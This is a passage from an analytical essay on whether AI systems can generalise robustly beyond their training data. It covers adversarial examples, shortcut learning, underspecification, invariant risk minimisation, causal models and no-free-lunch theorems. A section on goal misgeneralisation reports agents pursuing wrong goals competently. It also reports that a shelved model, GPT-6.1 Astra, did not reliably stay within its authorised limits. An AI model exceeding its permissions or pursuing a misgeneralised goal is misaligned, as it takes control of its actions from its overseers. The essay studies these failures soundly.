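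The possibility claim doesn't depend on who is right, because an inherited head start is also physical, and engineers could in principle give a machine something equivalent. But the answer does affect how hard that would be. If people rely on a simple learning principle, a researcher might find it next year. But if they rely on the results of an enormous evolutionary search, engineers may have to repeat much of it, and training on trillions of words might be a sensible way to do that. The objection from evolution therefore makes present methods look less wasteful than they do from word counts alone.

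### From brains to machines

Patel argues that "Humans are possible, digital computers are possible," and infers that a machine could combine a person's ability to learn with a computer's ability to merge what its copies have learned. But the existence of a thing shows that the laws of physics allow it. It does not show that people could make it, or make it from silicon. For example, no engineer can build an egg, though a hen makes one almost every day.

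Sutskever acknowledges that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case "things might be more difficult." If one neuron did the work of a thousand of the simple units in an artificial network, a machine with the brain's abilities would need a thousand times as many units as the brain has neurons. The expense could delay such a machine for decades, but would not make it impossible.

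A more radical objection comes from *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, which claims a formal proof that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work would grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to it, restates the theorem as the claim that no efficient method can take samples of situations paired with suitable behaviour and find a reasonably short program that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

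A problem can be intractable in general and still be manageable in the cases that matter. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a method that exploits this structure doesn't have to work on every imaginable pattern of behaviour. Evolution also produced human minds without copying examples of human behaviour, so the theorem would rule out at most one way of building them. The theorem is more relevant to the claim about method, since present systems learn largely from examples of what people write and do.

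### How robust people are

The premise about people also assumes that they are robust. Adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered to cause a mistake, are a hard test of this. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain resists such alterations, engineers know that some mechanism can do so. They added that if it doesn't, engineers should perhaps spend less effort on robust models and more on systems that stay secure even when one component isn't robust.

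Researchers altered photographs so that a group of ten networks would mistake, say, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. No pixel changed by more than 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. They then showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds to 38 people, who chose between two labels. For comparison, they also added the same alterations upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but fooled the test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

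Most people made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who saw spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who saw broccoli and cabbages. A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), put the rise in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points, a medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.66). Its figures appear to come from the same 38 people, so they don't count as an independent replication.

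People who could look for as long as they liked were not fooled by typical pictures. To detect weaker effects, Veerabadran and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with about 390 people and no time limit. Participants compared two versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck".

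Even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was reliable but small (d = 0.18). A network that was not used to design the alterations chose that version 85.3% of the time. Larger alterations influenced people's choices more, but people still made few mistakes when asked only to name what was in an altered picture.

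People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but it hardly affects what people see. How much they share is disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the labels that machines give to images designed to fool them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds the agreement weak, and close to chance once experimenters control for clues such as colour and the choice of possible answers. Weaker agreement with the fooled machines would make people a better example of robustness.

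But nobody has attacked people the way researchers attack networks. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate how each pixel affects its answer and alter the picture to change that answer. No one can do this with a brain, so the people in these experiments saw alterations designed to fool networks. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable to alterations that no one has yet found. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a system can cope with an unfamiliar scanner or a foggy road, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

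People can also fail when their circumstances change in ordinary ways. Sutskever observes that hunger, which evolved when food was scarce, is a poor guide where food is plentiful. He also compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and he likens current models to the first. People can therefore overspecialise too, although Sutskever thinks models do it far more.

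Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found that people can also fail to generalise. They re-analysed data from a game in which 175 people learned to brew potions by finding the right ingredients in the right order. In a surprise test at the end, people got the recipe right 64% of the time for potions they could have practised, but only 15% of the time for two new potions whose recipes they could have worked out from the others. The participants had no reason to prepare, and some had probably never learned the recipes they needed for the inference. Still, this is a steep drop for learners whom the argument describes as robust. Most of the five AI models did worse than people on the new potions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human score, as did GPT-5 when it reasoned step by step.

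*Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on simple video games whose rules the players had to discover. Most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while programs that learned each game from scratch by trial and error needed orders of magnitude more experience. But people solved 75% of levels, compared with 11 to 65% for the models. To win a level again, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route step by step, even after noting in their reasoning that a shorter one existed. The larger models did this less.

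This shows that a system can need vastly more training data than a person and still learn a new game about as fast. It doesn't contradict Sutskever, because the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text before the first game. They also received a written description of each position and some general hints about games of this type.

The gap is wider on other games. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 games made for people. On most of the games where the models made any progress, they scored 10 to 30% of what the median person scored and took 12 to 18 times as long. These results date from February 2026, before the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may well have closed part of the gap.

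### What the human example supports

Human learning is good evidence that machines could generalise robustly, at least under natural changes and up to a human standard. Millions of people drive in unfamiliar towns and understand strangers' accents, and no known law of nature prevents a machine from doing the same. But people also get tired and misread X-rays, so a machine that only matched them would still make human mistakes. Where users need far fewer errors, as in aviation, the argument needs evidence other than the human brain.

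The argument from human learning doesn't support the method claim. The existence of birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that any particular aeroplane design would work. If anything, a large gap in learning between people and models is a reason to suspect that people use a different method, though the evolutionary explanation weakens this inference. A later section covers what present methods might lack.

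The argument from human learning also doesn't support the forecast that these failures will fade without a direct effort to solve generalisation. Sutskever accepts that machines could generalise as well as people, but when he asks whether a hundred times the present scale would transform everything, he answers, "I don't think that's true." He expects current work to "go some distance and then peter out". He estimates that a system that learns like a person is 5 to 20 years away, but that depends on somebody solving generalisation, which his company is trying to do directly.

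His doubts about scale are an expert's judgement, and he has a commercial interest in them, since his company is pursuing a different approach. He says he has views on the missing principle but can't discuss them in detail, so outsiders can't assess them. The rapid progress since November 2025 doesn't refute him, because he expected current methods to keep improving for a while, and he didn't say how much improvement would prove him wrong.

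## Whether the fault lies in how systems are trained

Sutskever won't say what present methods lack, but others mainly criticise empirical risk minimisation, the standard procedure used to train the pneumonia classifier. This procedure makes the average error on a fixed set of examples as low as possible. If it leads systems to learn the wrong things, running it on bigger computers won't help, and the method claim is doubtful.

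### Why low error rewards shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape.

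At least three rules fit the training pictures: one uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A person would use shape. Training doesn't favour that rule, for reasons that apply to most networks:

1. The loss compares the network's answer with the recorded one. How the network reached its answer makes no difference.
2. Any feature that goes with the right answer in the training data lowers the loss, so the algorithm strengthens the network's use of it.
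3. Training algorithms tend to find simple functions first, and a shortcut is often simpler than the intended rule.
4. Once a simple feature has removed most of the error, little is left to push the network towards a harder one.

The rule a network learns also depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, couldn't have used the position shortcut.

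Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that a network can use a shortcut even when the intended feature is good enough on its own. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, with y equal to +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shape feature always equals y, while the background feature equals y in 90% of pictures and −y in the rest. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. With the usual loss, the first training step raises each weight in proportion to the feature's average agreement with y, which is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background. After this step, the background has 80% as much weight as shape, even though the classifier doesn't need it.

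In this small example, the background's share slowly shrinks towards zero as training continues. With varied pictures, it may never disappear. Long training moves a simple classifier towards the widest margin between the classes, and using the background for most pictures and shape for the exceptions can give a wider margin than using shape alone.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint. The story comes from a researcher's recollection, but it suggests that shortcuts can arise in any learner rewarded only for right answers, not just an artificial network.

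Geirhos and colleagues also argue that shortcuts remain even when a data set grows by several orders of magnitude. This fits what later work on CLIP found about varied data.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

Sometimes the training data don't even determine which shortcut a system will learn. Underspecification is the situation in which many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of

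β − 1/D

per day. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.2. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2.5. With the first pair, each patient initially infects βD = 3 others, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With the second, each infects 1.5 others and the peak is about 6%. The early data can't tell a health ministry which to prepare for. Which forecast it gets depends on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

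To see whether image classifiers have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from 300 million pictures, varying only the final stage of training. They then tested all the networks on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

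| Test | 50 ordinary networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ordinary networks' accuracy varied about 20 times as much from one network to another on pixelated pictures as on the standard test. A network's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the altered pictures. The larger networks were far more accurate on every test, which supports the optimistic view, but some of the variation between networks remained, and on pictures with altered contrast it increased.

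The same thing happened with ten versions of a network that screens retinal photographs. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Two of them had similar confidence levels on images from the familiar cameras but markedly different ones on images from the new camera. A clinic that bought one of the ten could not tell from the standard test how its version would behave on the new camera.

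D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a shortcut that the data force on every network, which should make identically trained networks all fail in the same way. But the differences among the 50 networks explain only a small part of the accuracy they all lost on pixelated pictures. If accuracy on those pictures roughly follows a bell curve, the best network would score about 25%, still about 50 points below its standard score.

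These results give the method claim some support. The better networks scored no worse on the standard test, so a developer could in principle use them without losing ordinary accuracy. But to pick them out, the developer has to know which change matters and test for it, and the forecast rests on the assumption that nobody needs to do this.

### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed an experiment in which the rule with the lowest training error is the wrong one. They labelled pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below five, then reversed a random quarter of the labels, so that even a perfect reader of digits would match the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one set of training pictures, 90% in another, and only 10% in the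 test pictures.

Suppose a system pools the two training sets. Colour is then right 85% of the time and shape 75%. When they disagree, colour is right in

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 65%

of cases. The best rule for the pooled data therefore follows colour every time and ignores shape completely. A larger sample would only make this clearer. In the test pictures, the rule is right 10% of the time, much worse than tossing a coin.

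Pooling throws away a clue. Colour's reliability differs between the two training sets and shape's doesn't, so a system that kept the sets apart could notice that colour is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), that uses this clue. Let f(x) be the network's score for a picture, where the sign is its guess and the size its confidence, and let Rₑ be the average loss in training set e. IRM minimises

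Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The second term is a penalty that applies when multiplying every score by some number w, which makes the network more or less confident, would lower the loss in that set. It is zero only if the network's confidence is already right in each set separately. A rule based on colour can't meet this condition, because the correct confidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds, is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. For shape it is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. If λ is large, the penalty for using colour outweighs colour's advantage in accuracy.

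| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on uncoloured digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

A developer who compared the first two methods by their training results would choose the one that fails. The experiment also suggests that the fault lies partly in the training procedure, since IRM used the same pictures and did about 50 points better. However, IRM required labels showing which set each picture came from. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both training sets, those labels would not have helped, and IRM would have had no basis for favouring shape.

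### What became of the proposed cures

IRM is one of many methods that try to find features that stay reliable across sources of data, or domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, leaving out each domain in turn for testing. Whichever way they chose the settings, no method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

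The coloured digits help explain why. IRM's results depend on λ, which researchers have to choose. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy in the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. (These are averages over three versions of the task, so they aren't comparable with the 17.1% above.) Choosing by accuracy on training-domain pictures favours the settings that rely most on colour, which IRM is meant to prevent. But choosing by accuracy in the test domain requires labelled examples from that domain, which these methods are meant to do without.

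*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM fails on variants of the coloured-digits task, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is the unstable one.

Newer comparisons are mostly discouraging too. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in an unfamiliar domain. The last column is for a network trained on that domain.

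| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen | 63.0 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Recognising actions by people, animals or cartoon figures | 67.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Finding faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Judging sentiment from speech, face and words | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That seems harsh, since the best method closed 44% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the new domain for kitchens, and 28% for motors. But these figures use the best method for each task, chosen after the results were known. One method came first in two of the four kitchen tests but last on motors, so a factory that chose it for its kitchen results would have done better with ordinary training.

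*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternatives to the ordinary training objective on phones that recognise their owner's movements. None did significantly better overall, and several did significantly worse in one of the two settings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) presents a method that gives the classifier information about the domain, such as whether a picture is a sketch or a photograph. This method usually beats ordinary training on pooled data, though the benefit is marginal for the largest pretrained models.

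Ordinary training could still be at fault, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out about the 2020 comparison. Researchers may just not have found a much better procedure yet. Most of these experiments use three or four training domains, which provide very little evidence about what will stay the same in the next one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether a network that has seen only photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and note that anyone who wanted it to would collect some cartoons.

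### What robustness requires

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in 2024 that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a wide enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly. The closer the agent's decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate its model must be.

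An agent might use a barometer to decide whether a small boat should sail, since low readings usually come before storms. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, a robust agent should let the boat sail. If the air pressure really falls, it should keep the boat in port. An agent that relied only on the correlation between readings and storms would treat the two cases alike. To get both right, an agent's behaviour must reflect that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, while the needle doesn't affect the weather.

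The proof goes further and recovers the strength of each influence from the agent's choices. Suppose that sailing gains 1 in calm weather and loses 3 in a storm, and staying in port gains nothing. The agent should sail if the chance of a storm is below a quarter. Now imagine a shift in which a storm comes with probability q whatever the pressure. Otherwise the pressure is low, and a storm follows with a probability r that an observer wants to find out. The overall chance of a storm is

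q + (1 − q)r

If the agent stops sailing once q passes 1/16, setting this expression equal to 1/4 gives r = 0.2, which means the agent has been acting as if low pressure brings a storm one time in five. The observer can reconstruct the whole model by trying enough shifts and recording where the agent's choices change.

The theorem applies only if the agent receives a description of each shift before it decides, and its decision doesn't affect the things that determine the outcome, just as sailing doesn't affect the weather. The set of shifts must also be very wide. A system that only has to handle a few new cameras may need much less information about causes.

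Critics of present methods can use the theorem to argue that present systems can't become robust to a wide set of shifts. Their argument is that such robustness requires a causal model, but present systems learn from passively collected data, and correlations in such data generally can't reveal what causes what.

The argument is weakest in its claim about present systems, because their training data include more than passive observations. Text from the internet includes reports of experiments and explanations of how barometers work, and a system that learns by acting can move the needle itself and see what happens. Even the coloured digits contained a clue about stability, because they came from two sources. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows what a robust agent must have learned, but it doesn't establish which training methods can teach it. If a system trained by present methods proved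 robust to a wide enough set of shifts, the theorem would imply that it had learned a causal model.

### Marcus, LeCun and a missing ingredient

Some critics think present systems lack a particular component. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the missing component is symbolic rules. In his view, neural networks generalise to cases that resemble their training examples but become unreliable on cases that differ greatly from them. He drew this conclusion from experiments with small networks in the 1990s, and he thinks it still holds for today's much larger ones.

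Marcus's favourite illustration is the English past tense. Irregular verbs such as "sing" and "sang" have to be learned case by case, and similar verbs often behave alike. But a speaker can add "-ed" to any verb, even one that resembles no other, as in Steven Pinker's sentence about Yeltsin, who "outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus and Pinker inferred that the mind uses both a network that works by similarity and a system of rules. Marcus blames the lack of such rules for a crash in which a driverless car hit an overturned double trailer. He thinks the car needed a general rule against running into large objects, whatever their position.

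This explains fairly well why Bhatia's puzzle model failed on boards one move from completion. A program with explicit rules for the puzzle would not have been affected by the board's starting position.

The usual reply is that more varied training data leaves fewer cases far from anything the model has seen. The results on strange distortions and unfamiliar games suggest that recent models also transfer some of what they learn to cases their training data doesn't cover. Marcus's early networks had three layers, so results from them can't show the limits of today's models. Rules also don't solve the whole problem, because a rule against hitting large objects helps only if the car can detect them, and cars mostly rely on neural networks for that.

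Current agents can also write and run programs or call a calculator, and both programs and calculators are symbolic systems. Marcus cites calculators as an example of what rules do well, and he could fairly describe an agent with such tools as the hybrid he has recommended for 30 years. An optimist could as fairly reply that developers already build such agents, so present methods already include a symbolic component. On this point they disagree mainly about what counts as a present method. They still differ over perception and everyday judgement, where nobody can write down the rules.

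Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the missing part is a model of the world. He argues that a system that learns to predict the next word of a text learns too little about how physical things behave. He would train machines largely on video and other sensory data. Their predictions of what will happen would be abstract, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To choose an action, a machine would predict the results of several and pick the one with the best result.

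LeCun has also argued that errors must build up when a model produces text one piece at a time. Like Ord, he assumes a constant failure rate, but per piece of text instead of per minute of work. If each piece has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of 1,000 pieces will be sound only 37% of the time. But models that reason at length before they answer can go back and correct mistakes, so the argument may be far too pessimistic for them.

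The part of LeCun's case about world models is stronger, and Richens and Everitt's theorem partly supports it. Predicting the results of actions requires much the same knowledge as a causal model contains. But it doesn't follow that a machine must get this knowledge from video or store it in a separate component. A language model might acquire some of it from text. LeCun has founded a company to build the systems he describes, so he has a commercial interest in his diagnosis, as Sutskever does in his.

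Marcus and LeCun have given plausible reasons to doubt the method claim, but they have not yet refuted it. Strong evidence for either of them would be a system that learned from the same data as today's models but coped much better with a wide range of shifts. The comparisons of training methods above include no such system.

Supporters of current methods are especially hopeful about learning by acting, because an agent that tries things out can discover causes that a passive learner would miss. However, its training environment limits what it can discover.

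### When the skill survives and the goal doesn't

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the far right, often passing the coin.

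The cause is the same as with the stars and moons. "Get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished them. The agent couldn't have told them apart by acting differently, because no action would move the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by behaviour, without requiring the system to want anything. In the new setting, the system still has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but it acts in line with another goal that also fitted its training. The definition also requires the feedback during training to be correct, which excludes specification gaming, where developers reward the wrong thing.

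One of their examples is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot too and kept losing points, although it could observe its losses and had the skill to explore on its own.

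The researchers also tried turning the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This breakdown was more complete but did less damage, since an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored well below zero.

Another agent gathered apples in a small world with monsters, and could pick up shields to protect itself. One version was trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so gathered fewer apples. A version trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200. More varied training solved this problem, as it did in CoinRun, but in both cases the researchers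 already knew which two goals they had to separate.

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples, each with questions about the values of two unknown quantities followed by a sum. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. The behaviour was consistent with a goal of always asking a question first, though here it only wasted a moment of the user's time.

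The effect of growing ability is clearest in a world where an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first, the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its rewards, and chopping sustainably meant the same thing as chopping as fast as possible. As its skill grew, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its rewards stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree and had no chance to learn from its mistake.

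This is a serious problem for the forecast, which assumes that general progress makes failures fade. A more able system makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, but if it has learned the wrong goal, it pursues that goal more effectively. Progress may also help, since a more able language model may be better at working out what a person meant, and wider training leaves fewer wrong goals that fit the training data. The examples show that greater skill doesn't by itself make a system more robust, but they don't show which effect will be stronger in large models.

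A recent case may be of this kind. In late September 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Part of the reason was that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. It was due to follow GPT-6 Astra, which had done so well on unfamiliar games a few weeks earlier.

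The report is more credible as a sign of a real problem because the company held back its own product, but several explanations fit it. The model may have learned to respect limits in its training situations but failed to do so in new ones, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Its training may have rewarded finished tasks without penalising it for exceeding its permissions, in which case the fault would lie in the rewards. Or it may sometimes have misread its instructions, like the agents whose accuracy fell when researchers reworded a request. Outsiders would need the training records to tell these explanations apart.

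The report also gives no failure rate to compare with GPT-6 Astra's, so it can't show that the problem grew with ability. But it shows that ordinary progress had not made the problem rare enough for OpenAI by September 2026. If a later version stays within its limits, what will matter for the forecast is whether OpenAI had to train it specifically to do so.

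## What theorems about learning rule out

The criticisms of empirical risk minimisation concern one way of training a system, so a better method could avoid them. But some theorems apply to every method of learning from examples. If one of them proved that no learner could cope with new conditions, the possibility claim would be false.

What a theorem proves depends on its assumptions. Some theorems average over every mathematically possible world, and ours may be unusually easy to learn about. Others prove that every method must fail on at least one problem, but that problem may never come up in practice. Many of these theorems also apply to people. Radiologists read X-rays at unfamiliar hospitals, so a theorem that covers radiologists can't show that machines can't do the same.

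### Hume and Goodman

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies our conclusions about things nobody has observed yet. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do so too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, this inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic can't establish that, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because any argument from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences from habit, not reason, though he thought the habit served them well.

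Nelson Goodman added a second problem in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is first observed before some future date and is green, or if it is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first seen after the date. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Goodman's companion word, "bleen", means blue if first observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before the date and bleen otherwise.

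Goodman answered that we trust "green" because predictions using colour words have succeeded in the past. The philosopher David Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, puts more weight on background knowledge. Nothing in mineralogy or optics suggests that the date of an emerald's discovery could affect its colour. The date does affect the colour of leaves, so someone who sees only green leaves between May and July still shouldn't expect green leaves in November.

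Goodman's puzzle is an extreme case of underspecification. Collecting data more carefully can't avoid it, since people always use a system after training it. Corfield notes that if we count time and place among the inputs, all learning involves a shift in distribution.

Neither argument refutes the possibility claim, because that claim requires only that a system succeed, whether or not anyone can prove beforehand that it will. Hume's argument also applies to all human predictions about the unobserved, including the prediction that AI systems will keep failing.

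### No free lunch

David Wolpert gave Hume's worry a mathematical form in 1996. A simple version appears in the work of Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Take a finite set of possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learning method A receives a training sample S, which gives the labels of some of the inputs, and predicts the labels of the others. Its error is the share of those predictions that are wrong. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, then

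E[error of A outside S] = 1/2

for every method A and every sample S that leaves something out. Wolpert's original theorem is slightly more general. The correct label may be a matter of chance, and some inputs may occur more often than others, as long as the average over labellings is uniform. The theorem also assumes that every mistake costs the same, and it can fail for other measures of error.

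Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with porridge. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Somebody has tasted six and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. The table shows how many of the two predictions would be right in each of the four possible cases.

| The truth about the two untasted bowls | Predict that both are tasty | Predict that neither is | Predict that only the first is |
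|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, every prediction gets one out of two right, whatever the first six bowls tasted like and however cleverly anyone analysed them. Tasting a seventh wouldn't help, because the eighth would still be equally likely to be tasty or not. In such a world nothing is evidence for anything else, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote critics who call it "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible."

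Wolpert doesn't claim that we live there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods. His main point is that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. In the porridge example, the expected number of correct predictions is

Σ P(f) × (correct predictions if f is the truth)

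where f runs over the four possibilities and P(f) is the probability of each. Suppose that both bowls are tasty with probability 0.7 and that the other three possibilities have probability 0.1 each. Predicting that both are tasty then gets 1.6 right on average, and predicting that neither is gets 0.4. Reverse the probabilities of "both" and "neither", and the scores change places.

Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, a common way of choosing between learning methods by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Over all possible problems, keeping the worst method instead would beat keeping the best as often as it lost. Wolpert can't imagine any scientist preferring to keep the worst, and he admits that it is difficult to construct problems on which doing so wins. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that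 nobody has managed to write down. He adds that the preference can't be justified just by observing that real problems don't follow a uniform distribution, because a non-uniform one could favour either procedure.

### Whether our world is friendly to learning

One reply is to state the assumption and test it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proposes that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all the datasets in Wolpert's uniform average are as complex as they can be. The chance that a program could shorten a random string by even 21 bits is below one in a million. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most came out far shorter than random labels would.

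They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3 was more likely to generate number sequences that a short formula could produce, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained networks with random parameters showed some of this tendency. The researchers also arranged tables of data, on airline delays and other subjects, as images and trained networks designed for images on them. The networks still learned to predict new cases, although the data had no spatial structure.

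Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that a preference for simple explanations could serve as a universal bias, letting a single method succeed on every problem with enough structure to be interesting. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type merely assume a convenient distribution over problems.

The evidence that the world has been simple so far comes from experience, so appealing to it doesn't escape Hume's problem of induction. But an engineer can build a good X-ray classifier without refuting Hume. She needs the world to be the way it appears, and a radiologist relies on the same thing. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't refute the possibility claim. It does refute a naive version of the method claim, that data alone is enough whatever the learner's inductive bias.

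The preference for simplicity that makes learning possible also draws networks towards shortcuts. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the existence of unlearnable problems from failures on out-of-distribution and adversarial cases. Even if the world is simple enough to learn from, the simplest rule that fits one hospital's data may fail at the next hospital.

### Guarantees relative to a model

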